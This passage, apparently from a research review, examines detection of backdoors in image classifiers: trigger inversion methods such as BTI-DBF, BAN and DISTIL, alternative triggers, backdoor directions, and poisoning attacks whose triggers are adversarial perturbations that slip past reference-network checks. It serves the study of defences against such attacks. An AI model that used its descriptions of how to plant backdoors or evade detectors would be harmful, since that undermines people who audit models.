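BTI-DBF depends on a clear separation between ordinary and backdoor features. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, found that optimizing its objective can appear to separate them without doing so. Nothing limits the size of the mask, so the search can select almost every feature. The network then gives wrong answers from the remaining features simply because so few are left.

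The measurement used a network with a patch trigger and a hidden layer with 8,192 values. The mask total was 8,054, and the loss on the remaining features was 2.17, close to the 2.30 of a random guess among ten classes. Adding a penalty on the mask total reduced it to 2,259 and lowered the loss on the remaining features to 0.26. The supposed backdoor features were therefore enough to classify most clean images correctly. A blended trigger gave much the same result.

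Xu, Liu and colleagues conclude that the features of simple triggers are less prominent than those of newer attacks, but their figures only partly support this. With the penalty, the loss on the remaining features was 2.80 for BppAttack, whose trigger reduces the number of colour levels. That is worse than guessing and suggests that those features push the network towards a wrong answer. But for triggers that differ from image to image, the penalised mask still selected 96% of the layer, and the loss on the rest was 2.25, possibly because too few features were again left to classify anything.

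The penalty greatly improved detection. Out of 20 poisoned networks for each attack, the original BTI-DBF detected 5 with patches, none with blended triggers and 7 with warping. The corrected version detected 18, 20 and 18.

Other researchers get different results from the original method. Mirzaei and colleagues report 84.0% accuracy for BTI-DBF on CIFAR-10 networks with patches and 85.7% on those with blended triggers. A detector that caught none of the blended triggers would be at most 50% accurate on an equal mix of clean and poisoned networks, so the two teams must have run the method differently or on rather different networks. *REFINE* (2025) shows BTI-DBF recovering a patch well but a blended trigger poorly. In *Checkerboard* (2026), which proposes a new attack, BTI-DBF fails to recover a dense trigger that covers the whole image.

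Xu, Liu and colleagues' detector, BAN, perturbs the network instead of the image. It multiplies each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, using PGD to find the values of $\delta$ and $\xi$, within a small limit, that most increase the loss on clean images. The resulting errors should be spread over many labels in a clean network, but in a poisoned network they tend to gather at the attacker's target because some neurons already provide a shortcut to it.

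The result varied between random starts. To strengthen the effect, BAN also computes the penalised mask and passes on only the features that the mask leaves out. BAN reports a backdoor if the errors then concentrate on one label.

The table combines their CIFAR-10 results for three network designs. Each figure is a count out of 60 networks, and the BTI-DBF column is for the corrected version.

| Networks flagged | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | BAN |
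|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended picture | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Slight warping | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Trigger differs by image | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| BppAttack | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| None (clean network) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |

The methods that search for separable features did much better than Neural Cleanse on the three newer kinds of trigger. But UNICORN flagged a third of the clean networks, while Neural Cleanse flagged none. Restricting the internal features evidently didn't stop these searches from finding misleading patterns.

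FeatureRE and UNICORN may have more false alarms because they relax the search in another respect. Neural Cleanse searches only for a mask and a pattern, whereas these two train neural networks to alter the image, which allows a far greater variety of changes. They can therefore represent a warp, but they also have more ways to make a clean network misclassify images.

These results come from a rival team, whereas the FeatureRE paper reports an average accuracy of 93% for its method. BAN's lack of false alarms is impressive, but the clean networks were all trained on a single dataset with ten balanced classes. BAN might do worse where clean networks already favour a few dominant labels.

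BAN also flagged all 20 networks in a test with SSDT, an attack designed to hide the difference between ordinary and backdoor features. The corrected BTI-DBF did too, while Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN flagged none. However, BAN doesn't reconstruct a trigger, so a defender can't use it to determine whether a suspicious pattern is one.

### How DISTIL generates a trigger

DISTIL restricts the search with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into realistic images by removing a little of the noise at each step. The default model was trained on about 64 million images. Mirzaei and colleagues expect this to keep the search away from adversarial noise, because each step pulls the result back towards the kind of image the model was trained to produce.

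The defender chooses a source class $v$ and a target class $c$. Write $z_t$ for the unfinished picture, which starts as pure noise, and $p_k(z_t)$ for the probability that the suspect network gives to class $k$. The diffusion model proposes an average $\mu(z_t,t)$ for the next picture, and DISTIL shifts it:

$$\tilde{\mu}_t=\mu(z_t,t)+\Sigma(z_t,t)\,\nabla_{z_t}\log\frac{p_c(z_t)}{p_v(z_t)}+\lambda\,\eta_t$$

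The gradient points towards pictures that the suspect network scores as more like $c$ and less like $v$. The diffusion model's variance, $\Sigma$, determines how far the picture moves in that direction. The last term adds uniform random noise $\eta_t$, which is meant to disrupt patterns that only work if every pixel is exactly right. DISTIL then draws the next picture at random around the shifted average and repeats this for 50 steps.

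If the suspect network gives the finished picture the label $c$ with a probability of at least 0.95, the picture becomes the candidate pattern $\delta$. Otherwise DISTIL tries again, up to five times. It then adds the candidate to $n$ held-out images from the source class and computes

$$S(\delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p_c(x_i+\delta)-p_v(x_i+\delta)\big]$$

If the altered images have an average probability of 0.90 for the target class and 0.05 for the source class, the pair's score is 0.85. If the averages stay at 0.10 and 0.80, the score is −0.70. The network's score is the highest score over all pairs of classes, and a threshold on it separates poisoned networks from clean ones.

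DISTIL searches for a pattern without data but needs clean images to score it, so Mirzaei and colleagues' term "data-free" applies only to the search. The score is another test of whether the pattern transfers between images, with the advantage that the search didn't use the test images.

Trying every pair takes a long time when there are many classes. According to the supplement to *DISTIL*, scans averaged 14.4 hours in round 11 of TrojAI, where networks have up to 130 classes. A faster version pairs each target only with the source class whose average features differ most from its own. This cut the time to 0.2 hours but reduced accuracy from 80.4% to 75.6%.

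The restriction may also favour natural triggers. Researchers developed this kind of guidance to make diffusion models draw a chosen class, so with a clean network it could produce a picture of the target class, and adding that picture to another image could well change the label. The supplement shows noisy, incoherent patterns from clean TrojAI networks, which suggests this didn't happen there. But those networks classify synthetic traffic signs, and the guidance might behave differently with classes the diffusion model has seen more often, such as birds or dogs.

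### What the diffusion model contributes

Mirzaei and colleagues removed or replaced parts of DISTIL to measure what each contributes. The table gives accuracy on TrojAI, in per cent.

| Version | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search with clean images and added noise | 74.5 | 73.0 | 65.2 | 64.9 | 60.5 | 57.4 |
| Diffusion model with clean images and added noise | 84.5 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 81.8 | 86.0 | 83.9 |
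| Diffusion model with added noise only (default) | 83.1 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 84.6 | 80.4 |
| Default without the added noise | 81.9 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 81.6 | 76.9 |
| Default with settings fixed in advance | 80.6 | 76.4 | 72.8 | 74.1 | 78.0 | 73.3 |

The top two rows isolate the effect of the diffusion model, because both versions use clean images and added noise. The diffusion model raises accuracy by 10.0 points in round 0 and by 26.5 in round 11. The added noise matters much less, since removing it from the default version lowers accuracy by only 1.2 to 4.0 points.

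In every round, tuning affects accuracy more than the noise does. By default, Mirzaei and colleagues choose the settings using some of TrojAI's labelled training networks. When the settings are fixed in advance instead, accuracy falls by 2.5 to 7.1 points. A defender who has no labelled networks should therefore expect results closer to those in the last row of the table.

The diffusion model's large gain also depends on which pixel search it replaces. K-Arm, an older method, also searches in pixel space but spends more of its effort on the labels that look most promising. In the same comparison it reached 91.3% in round 0, 90.0% in round 1 and 82.0% in round 3, ahead of DISTIL each time. Averaged over the six rounds, DISTIL is only slightly better, at 81.5% against 80.1%, and only because K-Arm fell to 61.7% in round 11. A well-organised pixel search can evidently work without being restricted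 to realistic pictures, at least when the triggers are patches and there aren't too many classes.

DISTIL has a clearer advantage on BackdoorBench, which includes a wider range of triggers. Its accuracy there averaged 88.5%. On CIFAR-10 networks with blended triggers, for example, it reached 93.4%, compared with 73.5% for K-Arm.

The reported accuracies combine missed backdoors and false alarms, so they don't show directly whether the restriction reduces the false alarms that adversarial noise causes. The main text reports the TrojAI figures as accuracy, but the supplement labels the same numbers as AUC. The ranking of the methods may be right either way, but a defender can't get an error rate from the ranking. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments yet.

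### Detecting a backdoor without finding the trigger

A high detection rate doesn't prove that the recovered pattern is the planted trigger. The clearest example is DISTIL's 84.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 networks whose trigger slightly warps the image. DISTIL searches for one fixed pattern to add to images, and adding a fixed pattern can't warp every image. The pattern it recovered therefore can't have been the planted trigger, although it may have been an alternative trigger.

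The target labels support the same conclusion. For poisoned traffic-sign networks, DISTIL's highest-scoring pattern led to the attacker's label about 72% of the time, compared with 65% for BTI-DBF and 42% for Neural Cleanse. In the remaining networks, more than a quarter of the total, DISTIL's best candidate led to a label that the attacker didn't choose, so it was probably adversarial noise or a natural trigger. DISTIL may have failed to flag some of these networks, so it isn't clear how often it correctly flags a network because of the wrong pattern.

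A buyer who only wants to know whether to reject the network can tolerate this, but a wrong label can ruin a repair, as it did with InverTune.

Xu, Huang and colleagues found a similar mismatch inside the network. For an attack whose trigger differs from image to image, they found that the internal features of truly poisoned images were clearly different from those of images altered by FeatureRE and UNICORN. UNICORN's recovered patterns have an average success rate of 95.6%, so a pattern can produce the target label even if it reconstructs the trigger poorly.

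### Suspects trained to resist adversarial examples

Adversarial training instead removes some of the weaknesses that could mislead the search, but it can also strengthen the backdoor. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, added triggers to 5% of the training images, all from the target class, and left the labels unchanged. They then trained one network normally and another adversarially.

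| Dataset | Trigger success, normal training | Trigger success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features that the networks learn. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile patterns and more on features that small perturbations can't easily change. A trigger is such a feature, and it predicts the target label very well.

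This seems to contradict Fares and Nandakumar, who found that such resistance weakened the trigger. The kind of attack may explain the difference. Weng and colleagues didn't alter any labels, so a normally trained network could classify the poisoned images correctly by their ordinary features and was less likely to learn the trigger.

The stronger backdoor also seems to be easier to reconstruct. Weng and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to repair CIFAR-10 networks with a complex watermark as the trigger. The repair reduced the watermark's success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% in the normally trained network, and from 92.7% to 1.2% in the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, the pattern recovered from the adversarially trained network also somewhat resembled the watermark. The comparison is confounded because the poisoned images had false labels in the normally trained networks and correct labels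 in the adversarially trained ones.

Mirzaei and colleagues argue that if an attacker plants the backdoor during adversarial training, a pixel search may find a pattern that fools a clean network more than the poisoned one. A detector that scores networks by the strength of the recovered pattern would then rank the clean network as more suspicious.

The two claims can both be true. Weng and colleagues looked for a trigger within a poisoned network, where adversarial training leaves less noise to compete with it. The warning is about comparing networks, and it's most plausible if the clean ones had ordinary training, because noise would then fool them much more easily.

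TrojAI's second and third rounds allow a rough check, because adversarial training is the only difference in their design. Mirzaei and colleagues' pixel search scored 65.2% in round 2 and 64.9% in round 3. Neural Cleanse fell slightly, from 63.0% to 61.4%, and K-Arm rose from 76.4% to 82.0%. So adversarial training didn't make pixel search much worse when both clean and poisoned networks were trained that way. A defender whose suspect network was adversarially trained should therefore set the threshold on clean networks trained the same way, since a threshold set on ordinary networks could let a poisoned network pass.

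## Can a perturbation use the backdoor without being the planted trigger?

A poisoned network usually assigns the attacker's label to inputs carrying any of many patterns besides the planted trigger. Some of these patterns are alternative triggers, which activate the same backdoor. Others are adversarial perturbations, which produce the label without using the backdoor. The two kinds can't be distinguished by success rate.

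### Triggers found without the planted one

In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) questioned the assumption that only the attacker can exploit a backdoor. They took the position of an outsider who has the network and some test images but has never seen the trigger or the training data.

Adversarial perturbations of an ordinary network look like noise, so any trace of the trigger in them is hard to see. The researchers therefore put a denoising network in front of the classifier and averaged the output over noisy copies of each image, much as SmoothInv later did. Large adversarial perturbations computed against this smoothed network contained patches of dense colour. A person chose one of these patches, or just its main colour, and tried it as a trigger on other images.

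The table compares the resulting patches with the planted triggers on ImageNet networks with two or five classes.

| Poisoning method | Planted trigger, two classes | Patch found, two classes | Planted trigger, five classes | Patch found, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.6% | 98.8% | 72.6% | 89.2% |
| Trigger hidden in the training images | 94.0% | 99.8% | 74.6% | 82.3% |
| Correctly labelled training images | 90.0% | 93.8% | 59.0% | 67.9% |

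The patches succeeded more often than the planted trigger in every comparison. The comparison somewhat favors the patches, because the researchers made several per network and seem to report the best one, and because they tested on only 50 or 200 images. But patches cropped at random from the same perturbed images succeeded only 8% to 20% of the time, so the choice of patch clearly matters.

The colours are further evidence that these patches use the backdoor. When Sun and colleagues planted triggers of different colours, the coloured regions in the perturbations mostly matched the trigger's colour, except when the trigger was random noise. Perhaps the network had learned to respond to the colour more than to the exact pattern, which would explain how a plain coloured square can work better than the original trigger. They also hid a black and white trigger among pictures of pandas, which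 are black and white themselves. No coloured regions appeared in the perturbations, but two noisy patches that looked nothing like the trigger succeeded 88.6% and 83.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the trigger itself.

They also ran the whole procedure on clean networks, which was the most important check. Fifteen people with some knowledge of machine learning each judged 50 networks from the first TrojAI round. The five who worked with the smoothed perturbations classified 89% of the networks correctly. Their patches succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned networks and 6% on clean ones. Five others used perturbations of the unsmoothed network and classified 68% correctly. The last five had only maps of the image regions that influenced the prediction and classified 52% correctly, which is close to guessing.

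This control shows that poisoning makes effective patches much easier to find, but it doesn't show that clean networks have none. Tao and colleagues used direct optimisation to find a smaller patch in a clean VGG16, and it worked on most photographs. The networks in the user study also came from the easiest TrojAI round. On 20 poisoned networks from each of the first four rounds, the average success rate of the researchers' own patches fell from 98.76% to 82.20%.

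In *TROJANZOO*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues built a common platform for 12 attacks and 15 defences. They found that existing detectors such as Neural Cleanse, TABOR and ABS often recover patterns that overlap with the planted trigger but aren't identical to it. They also found that retraining a network to ignore a trigger can introduce new weaknesses. A pattern that works after this retraining may exploit one of those weaknesses instead of what remains of the backdoor.

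### The backdoor direction

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* looks for the backdoor inside the network. The researchers poisoned ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks with four kinds of trigger: a white square, a faintly blended picture, slight warping, and a pattern that a second network generates for each image. They measured how the trigger changes the network's internal features, the 512 numbers its last layer uses to calculate the class scores.

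They averaged these features over correctly classified clean images and again over the same images with the trigger. The backdoor direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trigger}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trigger}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

Suppose a network has only three features, which average $(1,2,0)$ on clean images and $(1,5,4)$ on images with the trigger. The difference is $(0,3,4)$, which has length 5, so the backdoor direction is $(0,\,0.6,\,0.8)$.

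To test the direction, they moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along $d$ without changing any pixels. A full step was as long as the shift the trigger causes. (The printed formula omits this length, presumably by mistake.) The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% after 0.6 of a step and nearly 100% after a full step.

Part of this result follows from how the direction was constructed. Only one linear layer comes after these features, so a full step along the direction gives roughly the average class scores of images with the trigger, and the trigger worked on 97.3% of images. More usefully, the result shows that a single direction works for all the images, even though the trigger shifts each image's features slightly differently.

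The direction used in the test could be a mixture of backdoor features and ordinary class features. Moving the features towards the average for real photographs of the target class would presumably raise the same probability, but the researchers didn't make that comparison.

The paper also claims to prove that alternative triggers must exist, on the grounds that a network compresses many inputs into fewer features. A linear calculation makes this plausible. A small colour image has 3,072 input values, so if the 512 features were linear functions of them, at least 2,560 independent changes to the image would leave every feature unchanged. Adding any of these changes to the trigger would give a different pattern with the same effect. But that pattern could be large and conspicuous, and the same argument applies to clean networks. The argument therefore doesn't show that a small perturbation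 found by a search uses the backdoor.

### Patterns that survive a repair

The researchers next searched for perturbations that produce the target label and also move the features along the backdoor direction. They call the results alternative triggers, although each one is fitted to a single image. The search requires the planted trigger to calculate the direction, so an ordinary defender could not use it.

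These perturbations, which changed each pixel by up to 32 levels, succeeded on 92.36% to 100% of images for the four CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks, compared with 60.29% to 97.30% for the planted triggers. The researchers then repaired the networks with two existing methods and searched again. BAN's repair retrains the network while disturbing its neurons. Neural attention distillation retrains it so that its middle layers respond to the same parts of an image as those of a clean network.

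| Trigger | Planted trigger after BAN | New perturbations after BAN | Planted trigger after distillation | New perturbations after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blended picture | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Slight warping | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Generated for each image | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

After the repairs, the planted triggers worked about as often as random guessing among ten classes would, with one exception. The new perturbations still worked on most images, so the researchers conclude that the repairs had removed the trigger but left the backdoor in place.

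They also retrained the networks on the new perturbations with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the same perturbations still succeeded more than 95% of the time for the first three kinds of trigger. For the generated triggers, the success rate was 17.76% on ResNet-18 and 75.80% on VGG-19.

### What a clean network would have done

Those success rates support the conclusion only if the same search does much worse on a network without a backdoor. The researchers trained clean networks but tested only the planted triggers on them, which produced the target label about as often as chance. Neither the main text nor the appendices report a targeted search on a clean network.

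In their own results, ordinary targeted PGD, which does not use the backdoor direction, already had a 98.18% success rate on the CIFAR-10 network with the white square when each pixel could change by up to 8 levels. As a rough control, Nakkiran's results show that PGD with the same limit reached 99.6% on a clean ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The two networks were trained differently, so the small gap means little, but PGD can clearly reach 98% without any backdoor.

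The results after the repairs have the same problem. If a repair had removed the backdoor completely, the network would still have ordinary adversarial weaknesses, and a targeted search could exploit them. Success rates of 63% to 87% are in fact lower than the rate for Nakkiran's clean network. They could come from what is left of the backdoor, from ordinary weaknesses, or from both. (It is also unclear how large the perturbations were, since the main text gives a limit of 32 levels for this search and the appendix gives 8.)

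The failed retraining is also ambiguous. In the small experiment by Liu and colleagues, retraining a network to ignore the patterns found in it worked better on poisoned networks than on clean ones. Patterns that survive such retraining therefore look at least as much like ordinary weaknesses as parts of a backdoor.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* acknowledges that a targeted attack can make a network classify a cat as a dog either through the backdoor or through ordinary dog features. The search along the backdoor direction is meant to rule out the second route. The perturbations it finds align with that direction more closely than those from ordinary PGD, and the difference grows as the search gives alignment more weight. Because the search optimises for alignment, this result mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

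Adversarial noise would align somewhat with the backdoor direction even if it didn't use the backdoor. Suppose a network's first feature is ordinary evidence for the target label, its second responds only to the trigger, and its third responds only to adversarial noise. If the backdoor direction is $(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$ and the noise moves the features along $(0.8,\,0,\,0.6)$, the cosine between them is $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. That looks like strong alignment, even though the noise doesn't affect the trigger-specific feature.

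The paper's definition of the "backdoor region" adds to the difficulty because it includes all features that the last layer classifies as the target label. Any successful targeted perturbation ends up in this region, and so does any correctly classified photograph of the target class, so it is unsurprising that different searches converge there.

The targeted PGD results contain one sign that the backdoor matters. The table gives success rates on ResNet-18 with a limit of 8 levels.

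| Trigger planted in the network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 98.18% | 75.19% | 34.49% |
| Blended picture | 96.99% | 72.90% | 91.50% |
| Slight warping | 99.07% | 83.05% | 50.56% |
| Generated for each image | 22.34% | 7.14% | 10.70% |

On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, PGD reached the target label far more often in the network with the blended trigger than in the one with the white square. The two networks have the same design and target label, so the kind of poisoning probably explains much of the difference. A blended picture changes the whole image slightly, as PGD does, so a PGD perturbation can presumably reproduce part of it. But the blended trigger had no such advantage on the other two datasets, and each figure comes from a single network.

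The low figures in the last row suggest that a backdoor doesn't always make the target label easy to reach. The triggers in that row distort the image heavily, so small perturbations may not be able to imitate them.

Such experiments would be much more informative with two simple controls. Researchers could run the same search on clean networks, and they could repeat it for the other labels in the poisoned network to see whether the attacker's label is easier to reach.

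Until someone runs these controls, the patches that Sun and colleagues found are better evidence for alternative triggers, because they work on many images and the same procedure largely fails on clean networks. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* says the strongest evidence would be a single perturbation that works on many different images and networks, but leaves this for later work.

### Where untargeted perturbations lead

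If an untargeted attack on a poisoned network often produces the backdoor's target label, the backdoor may be the reason. Mu and colleagues observed that untargeted perturbations in poisoned networks lead disproportionately to that label, and they used this to develop a repair method, Progressive Backdoor Erasing.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports the opposite. In its tests of untargeted PGD on poisoned CIFAR-10 networks, with 20 steps and a limit of 8 levels, the attacker's target class was among the least common results. In the network with the warping trigger, it accounted for only 1.03% of images. The paper's explanation is that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest class boundary, which for most images isn't the boundary with the target class.

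In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) examined the question in ready-made poisoned networks from BackdoorBench, using the same size limit but only five steps of PGD. The table shows the share of 3,200 perturbed images that received the attacker's label in networks with 10% poisoned training data. These shares are calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix.

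| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 19.6% | 7.6% | not tested |
| Patch designed to excite chosen neurons | 17.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Blended picture | 19.5% | 0.2% | not tested |
| Slight warping | 37.6% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| Faint pattern that differs by image | 15.9% | 0.1% | 69.5% |
| Fewer colour levels (BppAttack) | 20.5% | 41.5% | not tested |
| Even split among the wrong labels | 11.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

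For every trigger on CIFAR-10, the attacker's label is more common than an even split would predict, which agrees with the earlier work. On CIFAR-100, the label's share ranges from almost zero to 41.5%. The patch's 7.6% is weaker evidence than it looks, because about as many images went to other labels in that network. Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the pattern is largely limited to datasets with few classes.

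An even split is only a rough baseline, since clean networks also favour some labels. Huster and Ekwedike's Fashion-MNIST results include clean networks for comparison. In the clean networks, the wrong labels were much less concentrated on one class than in the poisoned networks.

Dataset size can't explain the disagreement on CIFAR-10. The difference between transformers and convolutional networks can't explain it either, because the earlier work also used convolutional networks. For the warping trigger, a weak backdoor may partly explain it. In the network with the 1.03% result, the trigger worked on only 60.29% of images. In the vision transformers, the share of perturbed images that received the attacker's label rose from 11.4% with 1% poisoned data to 37.6% with 10%, so untargeted perturbations may use this backdoor only once the network has learned it well.

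That wouldn't explain the white square, which had a success rate of 97.30%. The number of steps and how the networks were trained also differed, and either could matter. The two 2026 papers share a coauthor, Stjepan Picek, but neither cites the other. Nobody seems to have tested the same attack on both sets of networks.

### Whether the perturbations follow the backdoor

A perturbation may lead to the attacker's label without using the backdoor, so Karayalçin and colleagues also compared the perturbations with the backdoor direction. They calculated a direction at each layer of the network, whereas the other paper examined only the features just before the last layer.

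They first tested whether the network needs the direction. They altered the weights so that the network could no longer write anything along it:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W$$

Here $W$ is a weight matrix and $\hat r$ is the backdoor direction. Across 33 networks, this reduced the trigger's average success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The drop in success rate is stronger evidence than moving features towards the target label, because it shows that the backdoor depends on the direction.

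The direction also contains ordinary features of the target class. The appendix gives recall figures, evidently for that class, meaning the share of its clean test images that the network still recognises. In the CIFAR-100 networks with 5% poisoned data, recall fell from 91% to 70% for the ordinary patch, from 75% to 14% for warping, and from 90% to zero for the patch designed to excite chosen neurons. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the other 99 classes were largely unaffected.

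Alignment with the direction is therefore ambiguous, particularly in the last layers, where the network determines the label. To address this, the researchers examined earlier layers and compared perturbations that led to the attacker's label with those that led to other labels. The table gives the average cosine with the backdoor direction for CIFAR-100 networks with 10% poisoned data.

| Trigger | Layer 6, attacker's label | Layer 6, other labels | Layer 11, attacker's label | Layer 11, other labels |
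|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Patch designed to excite chosen neurons | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Slight warping | 0.68 | −0.13 | 0.73 | −0.06 |
| Fewer colour levels (BppAttack) | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.12 |

When the trigger was warping or a reduced number of colour levels, the perturbations that led to the attacker's label already followed the backdoor direction in the middle of the network. Other perturbations followed it much less or not at all, so the ones that led to the attacker's label probably use the backdoor. When the trigger was either of the two patches, the groups differed only near the end of the network, which could simply reflect the label the network was about to output.

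The size limit is probably the reason again, since within it PGD can reproduce a slight warp or a small loss of colour but not a solid patch. The faint trigger on TinyImageNet also fits this explanation. In the network where 69.5% of the images received the attacker's label, the cosine at layer 6 was 0.81 for those images and 0.25 for the rest. But with half as much poisoned data, only 3.8% received the attacker's label and their average cosine was 0.30, so a faint trigger doesn't guarantee that PGD will find the backdoor.

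In the CIFAR-10 network with the ordinary patch, perturbations led to the attacker's label 19.6% of the time but didn't follow the backdoor direction in the middle layers. Perturbations can therefore lead to the attacker's label disproportionately often without clear signs that they use the backdoor. A defender could still treat this pattern as a reason for suspicion, but not as proof that a particular perturbation is an alternative trigger.

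### Perturbations that switch the backdoor off

Yin, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, also ran adversarial attacks on images that already carried the trigger, using six kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 networks. PGD needed more steps to change the label of these images than of clean ones, and at least 40% of the triggered images returned to their true label. Yin and colleagues suggest that the perturbation stops the neurons that respond to the trigger, so the network relies on the rest of the image.

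Karayalçin and colleagues found the same tendency in vision transformers, with roughly 20% to 50% of triggered images returning to their original class on CIFAR-100. In the later layers, the perturbations generally pointed strongly against the backdoor direction, as expected if they were undoing the trigger's effect. But they often did so even when the image received another wrong label. Moving an image out of the target class has to reduce the evidence for that class, so this measurement doesn't fully separate the backdoor from ordinary class features either.

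A more direct test would be to find a perturbation on the poisoned network, remove the backdoor direction from the weights, and try the perturbation again. A perturbation that used the backdoor should stop working, while ordinary adversarial noise should often keep working. The test would work only on networks that still recognise the target class after the removal. It also requires the planted trigger, so researchers could use it to check their methods, but a buyer still looking for the trigger couldn't.

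## Can a planted trigger itself be an adversarial perturbation?

An attacker can take an adversarial perturbation that already fools clean networks and use it as the trigger. Poisoning then makes the poisoned network respond to it more reliably. A clean reference classifier will often respond to such a trigger too, so a defender who relies on the reference would wrongly conclude that the trigger wasn't planted.

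### Triggers computed on a clean network

In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) sort triggers by their effect on a clean network. A positive trigger moves an image towards the target label, a negative trigger moves it away, and a neutral trigger makes no difference. Most known triggers, such as a checkerboard patch in a corner, are neutral.

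Their own attack uses positive triggers. They use a clean network to compute a separate targeted PGD perturbation for each image, and add these perturbations to a small share of the training images. To see how much the poisoning contributes, they trained two clean CIFAR-10 networks from different starting weights, computed the triggers on one and tested them on the other. They also tested each kind of trigger on a network with 1% poisoned training data.

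| Trigger | Success on a clean network | Success on the poisoned network |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation towards the target label (positive) | 74.82% | 99.91% |
| Patch (neutral) | 0.52% | 99.87% |
| Faint pattern from a trained generator (neutral) | 0.63% | 32.77% |
| Perturbation away from the target label (negative) | 0.00% | 0.01% |

The patch and the positive trigger work equally well on the poisoned network. A reference test would correctly identify the patch as a trigger, but it would mistake the positive trigger for an adversarial perturbation at any cutoff below about 75%. For triggers of this kind, the probability $\beta$ that a trigger works on the reference is therefore far above the 0.05 assumed earlier.

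The drop in success between the two networks doesn't distinguish triggers from ordinary perturbations either. In another test by Huang and colleagues, with a limit of 8 levels per pixel, the positive triggers succeeded 96.5% of the time on the poisoned network and 75.5% on a clean one. Nakkiran's ordinary perturbations, which had the same limit and involved no poisoning, lost almost half of their success on a second network. The training differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the planted triggers transferred better than the ordinary perturbations.

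A reference with a different design might do better. When Huang and colleagues computed the triggers on other designs, their success rate on the clean network fell to 61.4% for ResNet18, 43.8% for MobileNet-V2 and 40.9% for EfficientNet-B0, while their success rate on the poisoned networks stayed between 81.6% and 96.8%. But the defender doesn't know which design the attacker used, and a reference that responds less to the attacker's trigger will probably respond less to ordinary noise too.

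In that test, poisoning raised the success rate by an average of 34 percentage points. If a backdoor is the difference between the poisoned network and the one an honest trainer would have produced, the backdoor accounts for only those 34 points, and the rest of the success rate comes from an ordinary adversarial attack.

Networks learn positive triggers easily, which gives attackers a reason to choose them even if no defender uses a reference. Huang and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor for every label at once, so that the attacker could make the network assign any image to any class. On German traffic signs, with 43 classes and 1% of the data poisoned, their triggers succeeded 85.5% of the time and patches 23.6%. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data poisoned but still correctly labeled, the success rates were 92.2% and 10.8%.

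*Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, by Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), also leaves the labels correct. The researchers train a generator against a clean network to produce a faint trigger for each image. On images of the target class, the trigger hides the features the network would normally use, so the network has to learn the trigger instead. On other images, the trigger pushes the network towards the target label. They tested this on ten classes of ImageNet photographs with 5% poisoned data.

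| Largest change per pixel | Success on the clean network | Success on the poisoned network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 levels | 23.5% | 36.1% |
| 15 levels | 41.6% | 85.5% |
| 20 levels | 42.9% | 89.3% |
| 25 levels | 45.7% | 95.5% |
| 30 levels | 41.4% | 99.0% |

Poisoning adds only 13 points with the faintest triggers, but 58 with the strongest. The clean network in this table appears to be the one the generator was trained against, so an independently trained reference would probably respond less often. A success rate of 20% or 30% on the reference would still be hard for a defender to interpret, because it is too high for a neutral trigger and rather low for noise that transfers well.

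In both studies, the trigger differs from image to image, whereas trigger inversion usually looks for a single pattern. A trigger that is a universal perturbation poses a more direct problem for a reference test. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier attack on video classifiers that used universal adversarial patches as triggers, although people and some defences could easily spot those patches.

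### Noise learned on one medical model

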